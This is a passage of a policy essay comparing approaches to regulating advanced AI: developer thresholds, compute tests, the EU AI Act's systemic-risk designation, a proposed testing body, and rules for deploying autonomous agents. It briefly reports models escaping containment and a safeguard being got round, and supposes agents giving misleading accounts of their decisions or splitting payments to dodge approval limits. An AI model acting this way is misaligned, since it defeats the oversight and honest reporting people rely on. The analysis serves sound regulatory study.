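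Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* quotes Obernolte as saying that the bill focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models". That is accurate, because the bill combines an entity-based test with a model-based one. A company enters even the lowest tier only after it has begun to train a model above the computation threshold. Large developers must publish a framework covering each of their frontier models, but the bill does not require it to cover their smaller ones. A weaker model with dangerous biological knowledge, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, could fall outside the framework.

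The bill also brings back the question of when a model is new. The Under Secretary for AI Security, a new official at the Commerce Department, would have 180 days to write criteria for when a developer has "substantially" modified a frontier model and must publish a new report. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regular company-wide reports to avoid drawing that line.

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but could not lower them. If a cheaper training method let small companies build dangerous models, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

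The bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. Its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Developers would answer mainly to the federal government for catastrophic risk, but states could still regulate deployers and users.

### Jensen's test of computing capacity

Greg Jensen, a chief investment officer at the hedge fund Bridgewater, has proposed a test based on companies' computing capacity, whether or not they train models. In September 2026 he told the technology news site The Information that governments should regulate the largest holders of AI computing capacity like systemically important banks, according to his Bridgewater profile page, *Greg Jensen*. He suggested covering any company with more than, say, 5% of the capacity in the United States or the world,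 as 杨 reported in *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源，桥水：应对AI算力巨头进行监管*. He would also consider capping how much one company may hold, much as some financial markets limit a trader's position.

At most 19 companies could each hold more than 5% of the same total, so the list would stay short. The test would also identify a company before it trained a powerful model, which a model-based trigger cannot do. Jensen was an early investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Gestión's *Gurú de inversiones lanza sombría advertencia sobre auge de la IA*, so he has had a financial interest in the industry he wants to regulate.

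The test has the same weakness as judging an insurer's danger by its size, since it measures how much computing capacity a company has but not how the company uses it. A rule would also have to decide whether rented chips count toward the capacity of the company that owns them or the one that rents them.

### Three invented firms

Consider a rich laboratory, a start-up with a frontier model but little revenue, and a cloud company that rents out computing power and has never trained a frontier model. Suppose each company's figures have not changed for three years.

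| | Laboratory | Start-up | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per year | $3bn | $10m | $60bn |
| AI development spending per year | $6bn | $300m | $500m |
| Share of US AI computing capacity owned | 3% | Under 1% | 8% |
| Frontier model | Yes | Yes | No |

The tests would cover them as follows.

| Test | Laboratory | Start-up | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: frontier developer | Yes | Yes | No |
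| SB 53: large frontier developer | Yes | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act: frontier developer | Yes | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act: large frontier developer | Yes | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act: very large frontier developer | Yes | No | No |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1bn a year | Yes | No | No |
| Jensen's 5% of capacity owned | No | No | Yes |

Over 36 months, the cloud company earned $180bn and spent $1.5bn on AI development, enough to meet the financial thresholds for the FRONTIER Act's middle tier. But it has no duties under the bill because it has no frontier model. If it started to train one, it would become a large frontier developer under both SB 53 and the bill.

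The start-up is a harder case. Suppose it persuades investors to fund a $2bn training programme next year, while its revenue stays at $10m a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover it from the start of that year, before it spent the money. The FRONTIER Act would leave it in the lowest tier, because its three-year revenue of $30m is below $50m, and SB 53 would not treat it as large either. A revenue requirement presumably spares companies that cannot afford the duties, but a company that can raise $2bn can pay for an audit. On this point Ball and Ramakrishnan's test is better than the existing laws, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

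Jensen's test covers only the cloud company. If the laboratory rented half of the cloud company's chips and regulators counted capacity by who uses it, the laboratory would have 7% and the cloud company 4%, so the laboratory would replace the cloud company on the list.

The two kinds of company also need different duties. It makes little sense to ask the cloud company to test a frontier model it doesn't have. But the government could reasonably require it to protect its data centres, keep backup capacity and report when a customer rents enough computing power to train a frontier model. Jensen's test would therefore work better alongside a rule for developers than as a substitute for one.

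### Would naming firms entrench them?

Regulation can protect large companies from competition if small ones can't afford to comply. Suppose a risk framework, an audit and the staff to manage them cost $20m a year. That is 0.7% of the laboratory's revenue but twice the start-up's. If a law imposed the same duties on both, the start-up might have to sell itself to the laboratory.

The reply is that these duties would fall on the laboratory alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high enough threshold spares small companies and so reduces the pressure towards concentration that regulation can create. The laboratory would bear a cost that its start-up rival avoided. Kress and colleagues welcome the same disadvantage in finance.

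This answers the objection about cost for Ball and Ramakrishnan's own proposal. The answer is less complete for SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, which also place some duties on the start-up. The reports should cost little, since a developer that sells access to a model has to describe it to customers anyway. The penalties could be a bigger worry, because under the federal bill they could reach $1m per violation per day, so a ten-day violation could cost the start-up a year's revenue.

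A fixed threshold can also discourage growth. Under Illinois's SB 315, a frontier developer whose revenue rose from $490m to $510m would take on the whole $20m cost and gain nothing from the extra sales. This would deter few fast-growing companies, but it might matter to one whose growth had stalled. The FRONTIER Act's three tiers introduce the duties more gradually.

A law could also help the largest firms in ways unrelated to cost. A hospital might prefer a supplier that a government-licensed verifier has examined, even if a smaller rival's model was just as safe. Verifiers who mostly examine a few very large companies might also come to treat those companies' methods as the standard. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, and Congress's auditors would report on the verifiers' independence every year. Those safeguards might prevent favouritism, but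 official approval would still help a company attract customers.

Opponents of designation in finance also worried that lenders would expect the government to rescue any company it named. That expectation seems less likely for a laboratory named because of its models, since that decision does not imply that its creditors need protection. It is more plausible for the cloud company on Jensen's list, which the government would name because so many others depend on its computers.

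## AI: the case for regulating the most powerful models

A start-up that uses investors' money to train a frontier model escapes most of the duties that American states place on large developers, because its revenue is too low. The European Union's AI Act would cover it in full, since the Act's rules apply to models regardless of the developer's size. The Act also uses the term "systemic risk" for AI models, where California's law uses "catastrophic risk", and sets out a procedure for deciding which models pose that risk.

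### What the EU counts as systemic risk

The Act starts from a broad category, the general-purpose AI model, which can competently perform many different tasks and which other businesses can build into their own products. Under the working test in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language and its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it. Developers, whom the Act calls providers, must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

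The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society, and it must be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on the model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples such as easier access to chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and large-scale disinformation, none of which requires the provider to be in financial trouble.

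### From training run to designation

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, as the text stood in July 2026, a model enters the category if technical tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. To avoid testing every model, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

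Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. The provider can include arguments that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects these arguments as too weak, the model stays in the category.

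*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that providers must base these arguments on the model's capabilities. A provider probably could not escape by adding safeguards to a very capable model, whereas FSOC's proposed off-ramp would let an insurer escape by replacing its short-term notes.

Article 51 seems to classify a model as posing systemic risk based on its high-impact capabilities alone. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the model must also present systemic risk as the Act separately defines it. That reading makes better sense of the provider's right to contest the classification under Article 52, because otherwise a provider whose model has those capabilities would have nothing left to argue.

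The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It has to consider the criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII*:

- the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model)
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used for training, or its cost, time or energy use
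- the kinds of input and output
- results on tests of capability, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should use this power on ESM3, a model that designs proteins. Training ESM3 took about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the amount that triggers the presumption, but the annex lets the Commission consider the kind of output a model produces. The Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, which is awkward because its working test checks whether a model can generate language.

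A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, if it has detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. Article 52 gives this right only to providers of models that the Commission designated using the annex. It offers no similar review to a provider whose model crossed the threshold, even if much better models have since appeared.

| | EU AI Act | FSOC |
|---|---|---|
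| Target | One model, with duties for its provider | One company |
| How a case starts | The provider notifies, or the Commission acts | FSOC opens a review |
| Who must make the case | The provider if the model is above 10²⁵ operations, the Commission if it is below | FSOC |
| Who decides | The Commission | Two-thirds of FSOC's members, including the chair |
| Reassessment | At the provider's request, after six months, for models designated under the annex | FSOC, at least once a year |
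| Result | Risk assessment, incident reporting and security duties | Federal Reserve supervision |

The most important difference is who must make the case. FSOC designated MetLife 17 months after telling the company it had reached the final stage of review, then lost in court because its reasoning was incomplete. Under the AI Act, the duties apply to a model above the 10²⁵ threshold unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise, although the provider can still challenge the decision in the EU's courts. This makes the Act much faster, but it relies on a fixed number where FSOC had to give reasons, so if the threshold is wrong, the error affects every model near it.

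### Which models has the EU named?

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. A non-exhaustive search in late November 2026 found no such list and no announcement that the Commission had designated a model. Two weeks before the providers' duties began in August 2025, Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as companies whose models the rules would affect, but this had no legal force.

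The European Commission has at least dealt privately with providers of the most advanced models. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that the Commission's AI Office has received information from these providers and discussed compliance with them, but it names none of them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand access to a model, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or make it withdraw the model.

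The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about safety and security, and did not identify the recipients. By November it had publicly asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped containment. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* notes that the panel, appointed in June, contributed questions to those requests, but mentions no alert about a particular model.

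Outsiders have had to judge for themselves which models carry systemic risk. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the Dublin research group AIAL, concluded that two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models do, because of their size and technical advances. That is a reasonable guess, but a business choosing between models should be able to look up the answer. FSOC, for all its faults, told the public which four companies it had named and why.

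### Why aim at the model?

Regulators can apply a model-based rule before the model has harmed anyone. A developer has to plan the computation for a large training run, so it usually knows in advance that the run will exceed a threshold. The run is also hard to hide. A data centre that performs 10²⁰ operations a second, the size at which a 2023 American executive order (since revoked) required reports, would need about 28 hours at full speed to reach 10²⁵ operations. Few organizations own or rent a data centre of that size.

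Regulators can also test the finished model. To find out whether it can break into computer systems, they can have it attack an isolated copy of one and count how often it succeeds. FSOC could not make MetLife fail as a test, so it had to predict how thousands of investors would behave. The test result is firmer evidence than FSOC had about what MetLife's failure would do, though it doesn't show how many people would misuse the model or how well its targets would defend themselves.

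The dangerous ability also comes from the model. Suppose 10,000 businesses build products on one model, and attackers learn to make it reveal private data. Each business could add its own filter, but some would do it badly. The developer could instead correct the model once. This argument is strongest before release if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

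Finally, a model-based rule covers a new firm as easily as an established one. The Chinese company DeepSeek became the standard example in 2025, when it released a model that rivalled those of much larger American companies. A rule based on staff numbers or revenue could miss the next such company and cover a supermarket chain that was only experimenting with AI.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection was that some dangers come from the developer's staff, secrets and internal checks. The AI Act partly addresses this, because once one of a provider's models crosses the threshold, the provider must secure that model and the equipment it runs on. The Act would do less about their example of two models that are dangerous only in combination, if both were below the threshold.

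### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

The leading proposal of this kind for the United States came in July 2026 from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to TechCentral, he wants a new government-backed body, funded by AI companies, to test frontier models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, all frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

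The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, who had recently seen the government act without such a plan, welcomed it within a day. In June the Commerce Secretary had placed two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls days after their launch, because researchers at Amazon had got round one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide and restored them two weeks later, after negotiations that it said had followed no rules or protocol. The government had in effect designated two models without notice, published criteria or a right to reply. A testing body would make such decisions more predictable, but the government could still use its export powers.

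Hassabis modelled his proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers fund it and have a say in running it, while the SEC approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. This arrangement lets the government draw on the industry's money and expertise. But FINRA has authority because nearly every broker that deals with the public must belong to it, and Hassabis's body would not have that authority at first. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that international standards bodies in finance worked because countries faced consequences for ignoring them.

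FINRA also supervises firms and the people who work for them. It doesn't decide whether each share is safe to sell, whereas the body Hassabis proposes would do something close to that for each model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the example of the aircraft regulator, which fits the task better because it certifies the product and can legally keep it out of use.

The plan has two gaps in coverage. Hassabis would apply it to Chinese models but does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit them. If a developer in China publishes a model's weights, the body could at most bar American businesses from using them, and criminals would ignore the ban. He would also exempt start-ups. This does no harm if he means companies without a frontier model, but it undermines one of the best reasons for regulating models if it includes start-ups that have trained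 one.

### How a fixed line ages

Training compute was a good stand-in for capability while developers improved models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, because researchers could roughly forecast a model's performance from the computation and data that went into it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued that this relationship was breaking down. It cited reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest large runs, and an estimate that about 300 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of text were available for training, about 20 times what leading models then used.

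Caputo acknowledged that others disputed whether pretraining had stalled, but his argument doesn't depend on the answer. A threshold based on training compute becomes less effective once developers can make models more capable through other methods that use little compute or that the law doesn't count.

Reasoning training rewards a model for reaching correct answers by working through a problem in steps. Suppose a company spends 6 × 10²⁴ operations on pretraining and another 10²⁴ on reasoning training. The total of 7 × 10²⁴ is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, even if every operation counts. The company could then let the model work a hundred times longer on each hard question, and on those questions it might match a model trained with several times the computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the EU's rule with the revoked American order and found that neither attached any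 duty to this later computation, known as inference.

The EU could count the computation used in reasoning training more easily than Caputo suggests, since the Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Inference computation is much harder to count because it depends on how each customer uses the model, which nobody knows at release.

As training methods improve, a fixed computation threshold can miss new models that are just as capable as the ones lawmakers had in mind. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take only 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2026. Meanwhile, developers with larger budgets train models far above the threshold, so it starts to cover models that are no longer among the most advanced. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported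 that tens of models would probably cross the EU's threshold within months.

Raising the threshold fixes the second problem but worsens the first. France and Germany want a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption.

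The Act's definition favours raising the threshold, because it ties high-impact capabilities to what the most advanced models can do. This is a doubtful way to define danger, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become harmless when a better model appears, though governments may have had time to prepare. Raising the threshold with the frontier would release the older model's developer from its duties while the threat remained.

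The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and allows it to do so without a new law. That is more flexible than the FRONTIER Act, which would let officials raise its threshold but never lower it. But the Commission has been slow to use this power. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) noted that the EU's research centre published studies on the question in October 2025, and the Commission has described the threshold as under review. In the text of July 2026 it was still 10²⁵. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the Act contains no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically.

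### What should replace or support the line?

California's governor asked a group for advice on AI policy after he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), compares four kinds of threshold. It recommends choosing the kind that fits the law's purpose, then checking when regulators can measure it, how easily, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

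| Threshold based on | Example | When regulators can measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Before training | Misses small companies with powerful models |
| Cost | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Says little about how people will use the model |
| The model | Results on hacking tests | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
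| Impact | Number of business users | After release | Developers may not know, especially if the weights are public |

Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of a developer's size, citing DeepSeek as the reason. This criticism applies more to a revenue test than to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, which counts only spending on advanced AI. Bommasani and colleagues also conclude that lawmakers should not use training compute alone. It works best as an easy first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine more closely.

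Mistakes in a compute threshold do less harm if it only decides which models get tested, rather than which duties apply. Suppose 60 models were trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and tests would show that 10 of them are dangerous. A law that imposes every duty at the threshold burdens the developers of the other 50 for little benefit, and they will press to have it raised. If crossing the threshold only required a developer to submit to testing, and the heavier duties depended on the results, regulators could keep the threshold low, and it would do less harm once outdated.

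The AI Act has most of the parts for such a system, because providers can argue for an exemption and the Commission can designate models below the compute threshold. But the full duties apply before the Commission considers a provider's argument. Designation also needs clear criteria, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission had put off work on those criteria while giving priority to reviewing the threshold.

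Both steps would also need checking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that existing rules rely on companies to report their own computation. Bommasani and colleagues warn that when New York let companies decide whether an AI law covered them, many may have decided that it did not. A large training run is easier to trace than most uses of software, because a cloud company or a regulator can see the chips and the electricity. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that several campaign groups urged EU leaders in November to build the capacity to verify both compute figures and test results. Test results are harder to verify, because a test can miss the danger even when an inspector repeats it exactly.

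## AI: the case for regulating activities such as running autonomous agents

Tests can show what a model can do, but its user chooses its goal and which accounts, files and machines it can reach. The same model can draft letters for a museum and pay bills for a construction firm, but only the firm has created a risk that the model will send money to the wrong people. The basic argument for activity-based rules in AI is that if setting an autonomous agent to work creates the risk, the legal duty should fall on whoever does so, whether that is a laboratory, a bank or a person at home.

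Such a rule would reach agents that the other approaches miss. It would cover agents running on a small or old model that falls below any compute threshold and comes from a company too poor to count as a large developer. It would also cover agents running on published weights, which the developer can no longer correct. A large laboratory that uses its own agents for research would have the same duties, since it is a deployer too.

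The drawback of regulating an activity is that the rule covers many more people, which was Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint about the Texas bill. Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) cites a survey in which 52% of financial-sector respondents reported adopting agents, although more than half of those were only running pilots. How many firms a rule covers depends on how lawmakers define the activity.

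### How existing laws define an activity

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act and laws on financial services, personal data and online content. Reed is a law professor at Queen Mary University of London. Microsoft helped fund the research.

Financial law has the strictest rules on who may act. Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 bars anyone from carrying out specified financial activities without authorisation or an exemption. A start-up that used an AI agent to do the work of an authorised adviser would presumably still need authorisation, because the ban applies to whoever carries out the activity.

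The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires no licence. Its duties apply to any "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Reed and colleagues argue that choosing to use an agent is such a decision, so a controller cannot blame the agent for what follows. After its scoring system marked thousands of benefit claimants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, the Dutch tax authority similarly argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data regulator rejected the argument.

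Laws on online content have worked less well for AI. The EU's Digital Services Act covers information that one user provides and another requests. If a user asks a platform's own AI to make a picture and post it, the user and the platform have arguably produced it together, in which case some legal scholars think the Act does not apply. Britain's Online Safety Act has a similar gap. Its regulator, Ofcom, could investigate whether X had protected its users from illegal AI-generated images, but not how the separate Grok service created them.

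The GDPR held up better than the content laws because it assigns responsibility to whoever made the decision, whatever tool they used. The content laws describe the roles people played when those laws were written, and AI has changed those roles. A law on agents should probably copy the GDPR in this respect.

### What changes when an agent does the work

An agent decides how to reach the goal its deployer sets. It can use software tools and other agents, and it can act directly on outside systems, for example by making a payment. Regulators already hold firms responsible for their staff, so they could treat an agent as another member of staff.

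Reed and colleagues think that comparison fails. An agent may mistake a correlation for a cause, or accept risks that its deployer would refuse. Asked to explain a decision, it can give a plausible account that doesn't necessarily reflect what happened. Activity-based rules usually assume that a firm can foresee the risks of its own work and explain its failures, but a firm that uses an agent may be unable to do either.

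Rules that demand a result, such as fair treatment of customers, are less strict in practice than they appear. On paper, the reason for a failure doesn't matter, which seems to avoid this problem. But regulators tend to be more lenient with firms that followed official guidance, and internal controls can at best reduce risk. Reed and colleagues conclude that a firm's real duty is closer to due diligence than to a guarantee.

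Monitoring can also work against the firm that does it. A bank that records everything its agents do collects evidence of its own breaches, when it could have recorded little and pleaded ignorance. Regulators can offset this by going easier on firms that report their own mistakes, as Britain's data regulator says it will. A legal duty to keep records would be more reliable, because a firm could not then gain by knowing less.

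Agents can cause damage together even if every deployer behaves well. Suppose 500 small investment firms use agents that run on the same model, and each agent stays within its limits. If one news report leads all the agents to sell the same bond, the price could collapse within seconds. The ten insurers in the earlier example also sold together without agreeing to, which contradicts Reed and colleagues' claim that human behaviour is correlated only by intention. But agents could make such sales much faster. A British parliamentary committee has recommended stress tests designed for AI, which would look for this kind of risk across many firms.

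The Gradient Institute, which has studied how agents from different organisations interact, adds that no single organisation's controls cover all the agents. A duty on each deployer would leave that gap open unless someone also monitored the whole market.

### Four possible rules

Lawmakers could combine four kinds of rule for people who run agents.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who has the duty | How the law enforces it |
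|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | An agent deals with outsiders, for example by making contracts | The deployer registers it, and those who deal with it check the register | Officials cancel the registration and penalize those who failed to check |
| Human approval | An agent proposes an action above a set value or outside its task | The deployer | Inspectors examine the approval records and fine the deployer |
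| Access limits | A deployer connects an agent to accounts, data or machines | The deployer, with help from the bank or service that grants access | Software blocks the action, and inspectors audit the permissions |
| Liability | An agent causes a loss | The deployer, unless the law puts some of the loss on others | The injured person sues |

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, wants AI agents to have public, durable and traceable identification so that there is someone to sue. A supplier who receives a large order from an agent may not know who sent it. Companies already have to register a name and an address where courts can send legal papers. If the law makes deployers or developers liable for what agents do, each agent's record would have to name an accountable person or business.

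People who deal with an agent would have to check that its registration was valid, much as employers must check a new worker's right to work. That would spread the job of enforcement, and officials could stop law-abiding businesses from dealing with an agent by cancelling its registration. Hadfield also expects that agents may eventually need to own property and be sued in their own names, as companies can. They would then need assets or insurance to pay claims.

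Her scheme works when an agent needs someone's cooperation, such as a bank's to open an account. It does much less against an agent that breaks into a computer, since the victim has no chance to check a register. The number of registrations could also become unmanageable. If a company's 1,000 agents each created ten temporary helpers a day, it would have to register 10,000 new agents daily. It would make more sense to register the deployer once and require every agent and helper to carry the deployer's registration number.

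Suppose a retailer's AI agent makes 2,000 payments a day. If a person had to approve every payment and spent a minute on each, the work would take more than 33 hours. If the law required approval only above £1,000, and 3% of the payments were that large, one clerk could check all 60 in an hour. But the agent might split a £19,000 bill into 20 payments of £950, so the threshold would also have to apply to the combined payments to each supplier.

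The clerk might also approve everything without reading it. To address this problem, the Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, suggested that firms investigate when staff always accept an agent's recommendations, and that they reward staff for the quality of their oversight. A law could require the record to show the decision, what information the clerk saw and how long the decision took. Even so, an inspector would find it hard to prove that a clerk had not thought about a decision.

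**Access limits.** The FSB draft also told firms to give each agent only the permissions its task requires, a principle security engineers call least privilege. An agent that matches invoices to payments needs to read the bank account but not to pay from it. Firms could widen an agent's access once they were confident it behaved safely.

Limits are the best answer to the problem of foresight because they don't require anyone to predict what the agent will do. If a purchasing agent has a card with a limit of £5,000 a day and someone checks the account every seven days, the agent can waste at most £35,000 before anyone notices. A deployer can calculate that figure without understanding the model. Limits on data are harder to set than limits on money because a single leaked customer file can do lasting harm.

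Deployers may not pay for precautions if other people bear the losses. Suppose a company's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing £10m of damage to others, and a £30,000 safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of £50,000 a year, so it is worth buying, but the company has no financial reason to buy it unless it is liable for enough of the damage.

Liability works badly if the deployer is small. If the company has only £1m to lose, the safeguard saves it £5,000 a year, because bankruptcy spares it the rest of the £10m claim. Compulsory insurance would help, since the insurer would pay most of the claim and would charge more to a company without the safeguard.

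Lawmakers would also have to decide whether deployers should be liable for harm they could not have foreseen. Under the ordinary law on human agents and faulty machines, responsibility depends largely on whether someone could have foreseen the harm and taken precautions. A deployer could therefore escape liability by showing that the agent's behaviour was unforeseeable, which may often be true. Strict liability would remove that defence. For contracts, a United Nations model law described by Reed and colleagues makes the deployer responsible unless the other party knew, or should have known, that the system was acting in an unintended way.

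### What financial regulators expect of firms that use agents

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026, with 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms. CNA reports that the FSB strengthened its advice on agents, partly because of comments on the draft and growing interest among financial firms. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, and more intensive oversight is "critical" in higher-risk uses. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the amount of oversight should depend on the importance and risk of each use, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is.

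The FSB also dropped its June draft's suggestion that firms adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the final version, it instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB also notes that an agent's capabilities can change when it gets new tools or instructions.

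This change was sensible because a bank should retest an agent each time the agent gains access to another database, even though the bank would not interview a clerk again for the same reason. Reed and colleagues agree that agents do not think like staff, yet they propose that an agent should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. These positions are compatible because a regulator can compare an agent's results with a person's without assuming that both reached them in the same way. British law already requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

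The guidance is only advice. According to Orrick (2026), a law firm's note on the draft, the FSB did not intend it to set an international standard or address the risks of frontier models, though some of the practices would help with those risks. The draft also set higher expectations for large and highly connected firms than for small ones. The draft therefore mixes the two approaches, because what a firm should do depends mostly on how it uses AI, but also on its size and role. The guidance does not cover a supermarket that lets an agent pay its suppliers.

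Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, has binding rules but has been less specific about agents. Firms must achieve the outcomes in the FCA's principles, and senior managers are personally responsible for the parts of the business they run. Reed and colleagues think the FCA's published approach to AI suggests it would be unlikely to accept an agent's autonomy as a defence. The FCA's Mills Review, a 2026 study of AI in retail finance, left that question to future reform of liability. The review warned that regulators might be unable to identify who was responsible for an AI system's decisions.

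The review calls for regulators and customers to be able to find out "what an agent did, on what authority, and with what result". It also recommends that the FCA develop its own AI agents to supervise firms. These agents could detect problems spreading through firms that share a model, which individual firms might miss. According to Reed and colleagues, the FCA's work on guidance for autonomous AI had not gone beyond research papers and consultation as of July 2026.

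### The EU's duties on use

Besides its rules for general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act imposes duties that depend on how someone uses an AI system. It bans some uses and classes others, such as credit scoring, as high-risk. Under Article 26, a deployer of a high-risk system must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check the quality of the data it enters, monitor the system and keep its logs. A deployer that has reason to think the system may be creating a risk must stop using it. Reed and colleagues consider this last duty absolute, whereas most of the others require only appropriate care.

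The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

Article 26 comes close to what supporters of activity-based rules want, because it applies to small lenders and large banks alike. But the Act treats an agent as high-risk because of its task, not its autonomy. An agent that helps decide who gets a loan would face all these duties, while one that buys stock for a company would probably face none. The Act lists dangerous uses in advance, so it misses those that lawmakers did not foresee. Reed and colleagues also warn that detailed procedures encourage box-ticking, since an inspector can more easily confirm that a bank completed a form than that its agent is safe.

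### Where does autonomous deployment begin?

A rule on running autonomous agents needs to define that activity. It could, for example, cover anyone who sets an AI system to pursue a goal, if the system chooses its own steps and can affect other people's money, data or computers without a person approving each action.

A script that pays the same 40 suppliers on the first of every month moves money without approval, but it falls outside the definition because it follows fixed steps. That seems right, since its owner can read the code and see what it will do. The exclusion is harder to justify if the company adds a language model to decide which invoices are genuine. The model does not really choose its own steps, because it makes one judgement within a fixed procedure, but a forged invoice could still fool it.

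A coding assistant can become an autonomous agent when a programmer changes a setting. When it only suggests code, the programmer decides what to do with each suggestion, but when it can run commands on the company's live systems, it can delete customers' records. The same product can therefore count as an agent for one programmer but not for another, and their employer may not know whose assistant does. The law would have to apply to each way of using the assistant, because classifying the product would not be enough.

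An AI purchasing agent with its own payment card clearly falls within the definition. But the company could exempt itself completely with a very weak safeguard, such as having a clerk press "approve" before every payment without reading what is on the screen.

The remedy is to remove the words about approval from the definition. Approval would then be one way to comply with the law instead of an exemption from it.

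| System | Original definition | Without the words about approval |
|---|---|---|
| Script that pays the same suppliers every month | Outside | Outside |
| Coding assistant that only suggests code | Outside | Outside |
| Coding assistant that asks before each command on live systems | Outside | Covered |
| Coding assistant that runs commands on live systems by itself | Covered | Covered |
| Purchasing agent, with a clerk who approves each payment | Outside | Covered |
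| Purchasing agent that pays by itself | Covered | Covered |

The wider definition would cover a lot of ordinary office software, so it also needs a danger threshold. For example, it could exempt any agent that could not cause more than £10,000 of damage in a day. A company could then qualify for the exemption by cutting the daily limit on its purchasing agent's card to £500. Like FSOC's proposed off-ramp, the exemption would release the company from regulation because the company had removed the danger.

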